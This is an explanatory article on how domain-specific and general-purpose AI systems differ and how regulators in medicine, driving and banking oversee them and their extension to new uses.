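# Domain-specific and general-purpose AI: how oversight differs and whether narrow systems become general

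## What domain-specific, general-purpose and research systems are

A domain-specific AI system, also called narrow or task-specific, does one kind of job in one field, such as checking photographs of the retina for signs of disease, driving a car, or estimating whether a borrower will repay a loan. A general-purpose model, or foundation model, can do many different tasks because its developers trained it on broad data without one task in mind. Familiar examples are the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Regulators in medicine, transport and finance have long experience with products that have one stated use, and much less with models that have thousands of uses. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether narrow systems tend to become general over time. Both issues depend on where the line between narrow and general falls, which is harder to determine than these examples suggest.

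A research system is an AI system that people are building, training or testing to find out what it can do, either before they put it to a stated use or without any plan to. Unlike "domain-specific" and "general-purpose", which describe a system's breadth, "research" describes its stage of development or the reason for running it. A research system can therefore be narrow, like a network that grades retinal photographs in a university laboratory, or broad, like a language model that a company is still evaluating before release.

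Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, a research model can change category on the day of its release without being modified. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 3 also provides for a stage in between, when a system is temporarily tested for its intended purpose outside the laboratory but does not yet count as placed on the market. Medical devices go through a similar testing stage. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a retinal screening device, investigators enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics for the *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*.

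### How developers train each kind of model

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that almost all task-specific systems come from supervised learning. The developer collects examples, labels each with the correct answer, and has a computer adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. In a neural network, the computer adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections. The developer then tests the model on labelled examples kept out of training. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes a well-known case from 2016, in which Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on more than 128,000 retinal photographs. Ophthalmologists had graded each photograph for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, and the network learned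 to detect only that disease.

Experts need time to write labels like these, and nobody could write them for the whole internet. Developers of general-purpose models avoid this problem with self-supervision. The training program hides part of each example (in text, a word) and scores the model on how well it fills the gap, so the correct answers come from the data itself. Wang and colleagues argue that a model has to build some internal representation of text to predict missing words in arbitrary sentences, and that this representation is also useful for tasks the model wasn't trained on. They do not settle whether it amounts to meaning.

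The method also works on images. RETFound is a model for retinal images, and *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* describes how its developers trained it on cross-sectional scans. The training program divided each scan into small square patches and hid 85% of them at random. The model reconstructed the scan from the remaining patches, and the program adjusted the model to reduce the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original.

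According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for a leading model. Fine-tuning then trains the existing model further for a particular purpose on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. The people who fine-tune a model don't need to know how its original developers built it. Developers then add other software to turn the model into a system people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the GPT-5 model with a chat interface and web access.

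Self-supervised learning, like supervised learning, can produce a specialised model. One example is RETFound, which performs a wide range of tasks using a single kind of image. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* reports that its developers pre-trained it on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images, then adapted it with labels to diagnose eye diseases and to predict heart failure and heart attacks. Its design is standard for image models and has no features specific to eyes. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* attributes the model's speciality entirely to its pre-training data.

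### Three tests of narrowness

People who call a system narrow may mean that it was trained on narrow data, that it can do only a few things, or that someone has restricted its purpose. These usually occur together, so the ambiguity is easy to miss.

*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines narrow AI as AI trained for one task or a family of tasks. Wang and colleagues also classify systems by their training, and they still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone fine-tunes it to make a single kind of prediction.

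The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy instead proposes a test of ability, under which a system is domain-specific if nobody can switch it to another domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, cannot learn to sort mail from demonstrations, whereas an average person can learn to work as a cook or a driver with some teaching. The test is clear for Deep Blue, whose engineers built chess into its chips, but less clear for neural networks. A developer can make a network of RETFound's design read chest X-rays with new images and a new training run, without changing the architecture. The network is narrow if retraining counts as redesign, but if it does not, nearly every modern network is general, which is unlikely to be the intention. The test is more useful if training from scratch counts as redesign and explaining a task in words does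 not, though fine-tuning is then hard to classify because it falls between the two.

Regulators mostly work with the third test, the use that the maker offers and the regulator reviews. Article 3 of the AI Act ties a system's "intended purpose" to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The counterpart in American device law is "indications for use". In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) approach restriction from an engineering perspective and count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By that count, a model with trillions of parameters is specialised if it offers users only content recommendations. They acknowledge that the count depends on how a use is described. When a language model translates posts on a social network, its use could be described as "social media", "translation"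 or "next-token prediction", and the description affects how general the model looks.

Sources disagree about whether AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's series of programs for predicting protein structure, is narrow or general-purpose. *Keep the Future Human* lists AlphaFold as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. AlphaFold 3 covers more kinds of molecule than earlier versions, but most of the disagreement is about what counts as a separate task, and a biologist will count more tasks than an outsider.

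### The European Union's definition

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by what it can do. The model must display significant generality, be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and be suitable for building into many other systems. The definition lists self-supervision at scale as one way to make such a model but does not require it.

Significant generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion with two parts. The model's training must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The model must also be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to produce images or video from text. The Commission chose 10²³ as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training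 set. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one), so a billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Language has a special place in the criterion because, in the Commission's view, models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives such a range.

Training compute above the threshold creates only a presumption that a model is general-purpose. Nearly all of the Commission's examples of excluded models were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models trained to play chess or video games, or to simulate weather, are excluded because they don't generate language or make pictures from text. A speech transcriber does generate text and so meets that criterion, but the Commission excludes it too if transcription is all it can do competently.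 It likewise excludes models that only sharpen images, fill in damaged ones or compose music. Conversely, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if it shows wide competence. The classification therefore depends on ability, and compute serves as a proxy so that most developers don't have to prove it. Not everyone would accept the resulting exclusions. Keep the Future Human includes MuZero, a DeepMind program known for playing games, among its examples of general-purpose AI.

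The Commission has changed the threshold once, raising it to 10²³ FLOP from the 10²² in the draft that went out for consultation in spring 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. It did so after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative of what the law should cover. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's update, still gave 10²³ at the end of July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A separate threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP marks the general-purpose models that the law presumes to pose systemic risk, and the current argument is about that threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April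 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

### Four systems under the three tests

| System | What it learned from | What it can do | What its maker offers it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening device | Graded retinal photographs (narrow) | Detect one disease (narrow) | One disease, one patient group, named cameras (very narrow) |
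| Robotaxi | Driving data, sometimes on top of a general-purpose model | Drive, in a great many situations | Rides within set roads and conditions |
| Credit-scoring model | Past loans and their outcomes (narrow) | Return a score (narrow) | Lending decisions |
| Medical chatbot on a general-purpose model | Broad data, then medical data or instructions | Many tasks, medical and other (broad) | Health questions (narrow) |

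The retinal device is narrow by every test, but its authorised use is narrower than what the software can do. The FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, using only the Topcon NW400 camera. The software would presumably return some result for a photograph from a different camera, but that would fall outside the use the agency reviewed.

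Driving is one activity, but it includes responding to road works, ambulances and police officers' hand signals, and could be divided into hundreds of tasks. A robotaxi is still narrow by Yampolskiy's test, because it cannot take up bookkeeping. It is permitted to drive only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the designers intend it to work. Whether it is narrow by the training test depends on how the company built it. A model trained only on records from cars is narrow, while one that began as a pre-trained model of images and language derives from a general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes some robotics and navigation systems in its list of general-purpose AI.

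Wang and colleagues treat credit scoring as a standard example of a task-specific system. Such a system's permitted uses can be broader than the task it was trained for. For example, a landlord may use the same credit score to choose tenants, although nobody trained the model for that decision. A narrow system can also have high stakes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people loans among its high-risk uses.

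The medical chatbot is domain-specific by permission, because its maker offers it for health questions. It is general by training and ability, because the underlying model can also write code or a cover letter, however it scores on medical tests. The European Commission agrees with Wang and colleagues that a model fine-tuned for one domain can remain general-purpose. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company that did the fine-tuning takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

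Such a chatbot is most clearly described as a domain-specific system that runs on a general-purpose model. How its maker words the restriction matters because, under draft EU guidance from May 2026, which Mayer Brown summarises, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Wang and colleagues also conclude that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation.

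### Four routes from narrow to broad

A deployed system whose weights are fixed does not gain trained skills by itself. A retinal screener of this kind has the same abilities after a million patients as on its first day, unless someone uses the new images to train another version. A language model can handle an unfamiliar task when a user explains it, and developers can connect it to search tools or databases, but neither changes the weights. Some systems keep learning in use because their developers set up further training, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for this. When people speak of narrow AI becoming general, they are usually describing something that developers or buyers do, which can take four forms.

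Transfer occurs when training on one task changes performance on others. *Foundation models in ophthalmology* describes REMEDIS, a Google project whose researchers trained a model on 300 million labelled everyday photographs and then on unlabelled retinal images. When they fine-tuned it to predict macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, in patients from a different population, it needed 93% fewer labels than a model trained with ordinary supervised learning. The researchers wanted this benefit, but transfer can also produce abilities that nobody aimed for, so it matters most to the claim that generality might arise unplanned.

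Extension is more deliberate, because developers retrain or enlarge a system to cover more tasks, places or conditions. For example, a robotaxi company might retrain its own software to drive in snow. *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning* describes a looser example. After Google's 2016 network, which looked for diabetic retinopathy, Ting and colleagues built one that also detected possible glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, but this was a new system from another group.

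Combining several narrow systems produces a whole that covers more tasks than any one of them. A hospital might put a retinal screener, an X-ray reader and a speech transcriber in one interface. El-Mhamdi and colleagues base this route on the Church-Turing thesis, from which they infer that any general capability is in principle a composition of very many specialised operations. This inference shows only that general capability could be built this way, and is no reason to expect the hospital's three products to do a fourth job when combined.

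Replacement happens when a general-purpose model takes over a narrow system's job and is restricted to that job. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior* (2025) tested candidates for such a swap by fine-tuning DINOv2, a model pre-trained on natural images, for the same eye-disease tasks as the specialist model RETFound. A clinic that replaced RETFound with the fine-tuned DINOv2 would still offer the same screening, and no narrow system would have become broader.

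## What the rules require of AI in medicine, transport and finance

When a developer extends a narrow system, or a buyer replaces it with a general-purpose model, each field's rules determine whether they need outside approval first. The rules also reflect what regulators think could go wrong. Medical regulators review a product before sale and approve it for a stated use. Many governments are moving towards approving driverless cars based on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. US federal law instead lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Bank supervisors mostly examine how a bank manages its models and do not approve the models themselves.

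### Medical devices in the United States

Software is a medical device in American law if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers that intention from labels, advertising and the maker's other conduct. A company that sells a chatbot for general writing and research therefore doesn't need device authorisation merely because the chatbot can discuss a rash. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that gives doctors recommendations, if the doctor can independently review the basis for each one. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a retinal screener is still a device.

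The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For image-reading software, makers often submit results on stored scans that experts have already labelled, so they may not need a new clinical trial. Because the device is judged against the predicate, its clearance is weak evidence of safety and effectiveness if the evidence for the predicate was weak.

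A new kind of device with no predicate can use the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate, as IDx-DR did in 2018. The FDA weighs the device's probable benefits against its risks. If it grants the request, it creates a new device category with conditions, called special controls, that later devices in the category must meet. The special controls for retinal diagnostic software include clinical testing under the expected conditions of use, measurements of how much results vary with the operator and the camera, and a training programme for operators. The maker must also have a protocol that defines how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Once this category existed, Eyenuk's competing product, EyeArt, could take the 510(k) route in 2020 with IDx-DR as its predicate.

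Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, go through premarket approval. The maker has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The evidence must be about the device itself, usually including clinical trials, and the maker cannot rely on equivalence to another device. The FDA sometimes moves a type of software to a lower class as experience with it grows. ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, needed premarket approval in 1998. In 2020 the FDA moved such image analysers to class II, and makers of new ones can now use 510(k).

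After clearance, a maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. This works well enough for hardware that changes every few years, but a company could retrain a neural network every month. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA power to authorise a change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

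The FDA's guidance recommends that a plan for changing an AI device have three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker expects to make, such as retraining to reduce false alarms or accepting images from another camera. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will make and test each change, including how it will collect data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the model, release the update and inform users. It also states which results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

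Suppose the maker of a retinal screener wants the option to support more cameras. Its plan might limit the change to cameras that meet a minimum resolution and field of view. The protocol might require images of several hundred patients from each new camera, grades from independent ophthalmologists, and sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software catches) no more than two percentage points below the authorised version's. The maker adds any camera that passes to the label. If a camera fails, the maker can't relax the threshold and try again under the same plan, because departing from the protocol generally requires a new submission.

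A plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so it could not turn a diabetes screener into a glaucoma screener. Under the 2022 law, only the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan, can serve as a predicate for later devices. Otherwise, a competitor could claim equivalence to a version the agency had never reviewed.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days of learning of them. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. These duties suit a broken infusion pump better than a classifier. If screening software misses early retinopathy, the patient goes home reassured, and the disease may come to light years later without anybody connecting it to the software. The FDA can order further studies of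 some devices or make monitoring a condition of authorisation, but it has no general rule requiring continuous measurement of every AI device's accuracy in use.

### Medical devices in the European Union

European device law, Regulation 2017/745, also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but no central agency authorises most devices. Makers of all but the lowest-risk products apply to a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a national government has designated to assess such products. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the lowest class for which software usually needs this assessment. It is in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

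The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines technical documentation, including a clinical evaluation. Makers cannot rely on equivalence as readily as under 510(k), because the clinical evaluation must support the device's own claims even when it uses data from a similar product. The maker must inform the notified body of substantial changes, and the body decides whether they need further assessment. After sale, the maker must follow a surveillance plan, keep collecting clinical data where appropriate, and report serious incidents within 15 days at most.

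The AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The provider, normally the maker, must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, which for a retinal screener includes the ages, ethnic groups and cameras found in the clinics that will use it. The system must keep logs automatically, reach a declared level of accuracy, and allow a person to understand its limits, override it or stop it. The clinic must also follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its operation.

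The Act requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. As with the change control plan in the FDA's guidance, the reviewer examines the procedure for changing the model once, instead of examining every new version.

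These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the start dates set by an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Duties for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products covered by other EU laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. For now, a retinal screener sold in Europe has to satisfy device law, and its maker can prepare for the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

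### Automated driving under the UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two instruments for automated driving systems. The instruments have nearly the same technical content but different legal effects. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task and, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, exclude assisted driving, where a person is still responsible for watching the road.

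One instrument is UN Regulation No. 185, made under an agreement of 1958. It provides for type approval, in which a government authority approves a vehicle design before sale and other participating countries recognise the approval. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under an agreement of 1998, which countries write into their own law. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle software company AUTOCRYPT, they can do so through type approval or by letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement but can take part through this second instrument.

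Neither instrument makes driverless cars legal everywhere at once. The formal notice for Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives governments six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month for the rules to enter into force. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties object, and a country that objects in time is not bound by it.

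Approval applies within the system's operational design domain, which a manufacturer might define as dry or wet roads with lane markings, speeds up to 80 km/h and no snow. Within those limits, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). It must handle ordinary traffic, critical situations and its own failures. According to AUTOCRYPT, one type of system may ask a person in the vehicle to take over when it cannot continue, but it must check that the person is ready. If the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. Another type must manage without anyone taking over.

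The standard of a competent and careful driver can't be reduced to a test score. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, contrasts the safety case with a single performance threshold. A threshold, such as a maximum number of collisions in a set of test drives, would be simple to check. But a manufacturer could tune its system to the chosen drives, and a few hundred drives would include hardly any of the rare situations that cause serious crashes.

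A safety case starts with a claim, for example that the vehicle drives safely at night within its design domain. The manufacturer divides this into smaller claims, for instance that the sensors detect a pedestrian in dark clothing early enough for the vehicle to stop. It then gives evidence for each one and explains why that evidence is sufficient. An assessor can accept the measurements and still reject the argument, perhaps because the manufacturer tested only pedestrians who were walking upright.

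The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists all three as required parts of validation. Simulation can run a dangerous situation thousands of times with small variations, but its results depend on how well the simulated sensors and road users match real ones, so manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible. On a test track, engineers can safely stage dangerous scenes, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, but only a limited number of them. Driving on public roads exposes the system to events that nobody thought to stage, but the worst of these are rare.

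The manufacturer must also have a safety management system that passes an audit. This system consists of procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility for them and correcting problems throughout the product's life. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles in use and reports safety-related incidents and failures. Each vehicle records safety-relevant data, which investigators can use after a crash.

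In meeting records included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. This lets the same rules apply to a shuttle on a fixed route and a robotaxi in a large city. It also leaves more to assessors' judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. In March 2026 the group was still working on guidance for interpreting the rules.

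National law still matters where a country accepts UN approval. Gardner expects the UN rules to inform the technical stage in the United Kingdom, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds its own authorisation, licensing and rules for vehicles in use. The EU already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). China's representative told the UN working party that the country's national regulation builds on the draft with more detailed provisions.

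### Automated driving in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before sale. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not whether a computer can drive competently. A conventional car with an automated driving system can therefore meet every federal standard without its maker submitting a safety case to anyone. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards that assume a human driver.

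Federal control comes mainly after release. NHTSA can investigate a defect and require a recall, which for driving software often means updating the whole fleet. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems. The US representative welcomed the UN draft and said the government would publish it for public comment. American rules may therefore move closer to the UN approach, although a request for comments does not change the law.

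States decide who may operate self-driving vehicles on their roads, and their rules differ widely. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company must specify its operational design domain, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise after a crash in 2023. A separate commission regulates paid rides. Texas, under a law passed in 2025, requires a statewide authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. To get one, a company must attest, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe state if the system fails, but it does not have to prove this in a state test.

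### Statistical models in American banks

An American bank can start using a new credit-scoring model without a supervisor's permission, but supervisors look at how the bank manages model risk, the possibility of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. From 2011 their main reference was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 it was replaced by new guidance from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

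The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that do not use such theory. How closely a model should be checked depends on its materiality, which combines the size of the business that relies on it with the importance of its purpose. A model that sets capital for a large mortgage portfolio needs more scrutiny than one that forecasts calls to a help desk, even if both use the same mathematics.

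Validation normally happens before first use and has three components. One is the review of conceptual soundness, which examines the model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data. A reviewer of a credit model might ask why the developers left out loans from a recession, or whether a variable such as length of employment means the same thing for a nurse and a freelance driver. According to the 2026 guidance, theory is not always the most practical basis for this review. For some models, a bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.

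Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 300 should default. If 450 do, the model's estimate was a third too low, and the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Through ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model is becoming less accurate, and whether products, customers or the economy have changed in ways that could make it so. The people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence from its developers and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

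Banks buy many of their models, and a vendor may keep the code and training data secret. Under the guidance, it is still sound practice for banks to validate vendor products, which includes having some understanding of their design and data. The agencies were revising their wider guidance on outside suppliers in late 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

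This guidance does not bind a bank in the way that an FDA decision binds a device maker. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices, which the OCC (2026) presented as part of an effort to focus supervision on the most significant risks. A bank therefore does not break a rule merely by skipping a validation, but it may have trouble defending itself if the model then causes large losses.

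### Generative AI and agents in banks

SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies say they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's general risk management should determine the controls for them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, objects that this leaves bankers to work out for themselves how to treat agents. The gap is awkward for a bank that replaces a narrow model with a general-purpose one, because the detailed guidance covers only the old model.

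In April 2026 the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request gathers comments and imposes no rules, as *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, 2026) pointed out in June. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December, but they have been questioning banks directly. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were asking about advanced models, including whether the banks use Chinese technology and can control increasingly autonomous systems.

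The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, rather than in the usual sense of an AI far more capable than people. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems.

The framework ranks uses by their possible consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, more than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This resembles the European test of intended purpose, since the same language model could be low-risk in one department and high-risk in another.

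Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how a bank may set those limits. Before deployment and after a material change, the bank may document what the system is for, what it is not for, which data and other systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must step in. A person might approve each action in advance, or monitor the system and intervene if needed. Like a medical device's indications for use, this record states what a general-purpose model is for, but the bank writes it and no agency approves it. The framework creates no enforceable requirements.

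These systems are harder to validate than a credit score. The same prompt can produce different answers, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. A vendor may also update the underlying model, leaving the bank with test results for a model it no longer uses. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework allows for both problems by letting the scope and frequency of checks vary with how fast a system changes and how unpredictable it is.

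### Limits on automated trading

For automated trading, regulators rely heavily on limits that apply to every order, whatever produced it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with access to an exchange to have automatic controls. These must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken because of their price, their size or their duplication of earlier orders. The broker must keep direct control of these checks, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year.

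The controls sit between the trading program and the exchange. If a program that normally trades a few thousand shares sends an order for five million because of a misplaced decimal point, the controls compare the order with the limit and reject it before it reaches the market. They don't depend on the program's strategy, so they work equally well on a ten-line script, a neural network or a language model acting as an agent.

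European rules are more specific. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, investment firms that trade by algorithm must set price collars, which block orders too far from a reference price, and must limit the value and volume of orders and the number of messages. They must also have a kill switch that can cancel all outstanding orders at once. Firms must test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment.

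These limits are much better at capping the damage from a single bad order than at preventing a bad strategy. A program can lose money steadily through orders that each fall within the limits, and many firms' programs can sell at once without any of them breaking a rule. Limits also need an output that is easy to measure. An order's price and quantity can be capped, but there is no similar cap for how wrong a diagnosis can be.

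### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit must also tell the applicant the specific principal reasons or that they have the right to request them. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. These requirements apply even when the lender uses a model that is difficult to explain.

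The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to identify why a points-based score led to a rejection. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed average 45 points for income, 30 for length of credit history and 20 for existing debt, and a rejected applicant gets 40, 10 and 15. The shortfalls are 5, 20 and 5, so the short credit history is the main reason.

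A neural network has no separate points to compare, because the effect of one factor may depend on all the others. Lenders can use methods that estimate each factor's contribution to a particular score, but different methods can give different main reasons for the same refusal. In practice, the duty to give reasons therefore favours systems with a modest number of meaningful inputs. It would be difficult to meet with a language model that read an applicant's whole file and returned a verdict. The model could produce a fluent explanation, but the lender would still have to know that it matched the cause of the refusal.

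The EU AI Act's high-risk duties will cover credit scoring of individuals, but providers of scoring systems will assess their own compliance, without a notified body. From November 2026, the EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive will also give borrowers a right to an explanation and to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess them.

### One change under each regime

The rules for medicine, transport and finance differ most clearly in how they treat a modest extension of a working system. The table shows this for a retinal screener that gets a new camera, a robotaxi service that moves to a new city, and a credit model that a bank starts using for a new group of borrowers.

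| Change | Who must agree | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| New camera, US | The FDA, unless an authorised plan covers the change | Performance on images from the new camera |
| New camera, EU | The notified body, if the change is substantial | Continued safety and performance, with updated documentation |
| New city, UN type approval | The approval authority, if the design domain changes, and whoever licenses the service | A safety case that covers the city's conditions |
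| New city, California | The motor vehicle department, if the city is outside the permitted domain, and the commission for paid rides | Ability to operate in the new area, and plans for passenger safety |
| New city, Texas | Nobody further, if the statewide authorisation covers the service | Continued truth of the company's statements |
| New borrowers, US | The bank's own reviewers | Further analysis of the new use, and suitable controls |

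The FDA first cleared EyeArt for two Canon cameras, and its maker, Eyenuk, obtained a further clearance in 2023 to add the Topcon NW400, the camera that IDx-DR uses. Cameras differ in colour, sharpness and field of view, and a network may have learned to depend on such details, even though a human grader would hardly notice the switch. If EyeArt had had a change control plan that covered new cameras, the FDA would have reviewed the plan's tests and thresholds in advance, and Eyenuk could then have run the agreed tests and released the update itself.

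The robotaxi's legal boundary may differ from the city limits, because a manufacturer can define its design domain by conditions. A new city with similar roads and weather may already fall inside that domain. If the new city has trams and the old one did not, the manufacturer has to extend the domain and add claims and evidence about trams to its safety case. Approval of the vehicle also doesn't settle whether the company may carry paying passengers there. Under the Texas rules, the company would make much the same technical judgement, but it wouldn't have to submit its evidence to an authority first.

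The bank faces the fewest external hurdles, but it may have the most difficulty getting evidence. Suppose it trained its model on salaried workers and now wants to lend to people with irregular income from delivery apps. Under SR 26-2, this counts as use beyond the original application, and sound practice includes considering additional analysis and reviewing controls. A camera maker can collect new images and have experts grade them within weeks, but the bank has to wait a year or more to learn who repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank could gather evidence without risking much money by starting with small loans to a limited number of the new borrowers.

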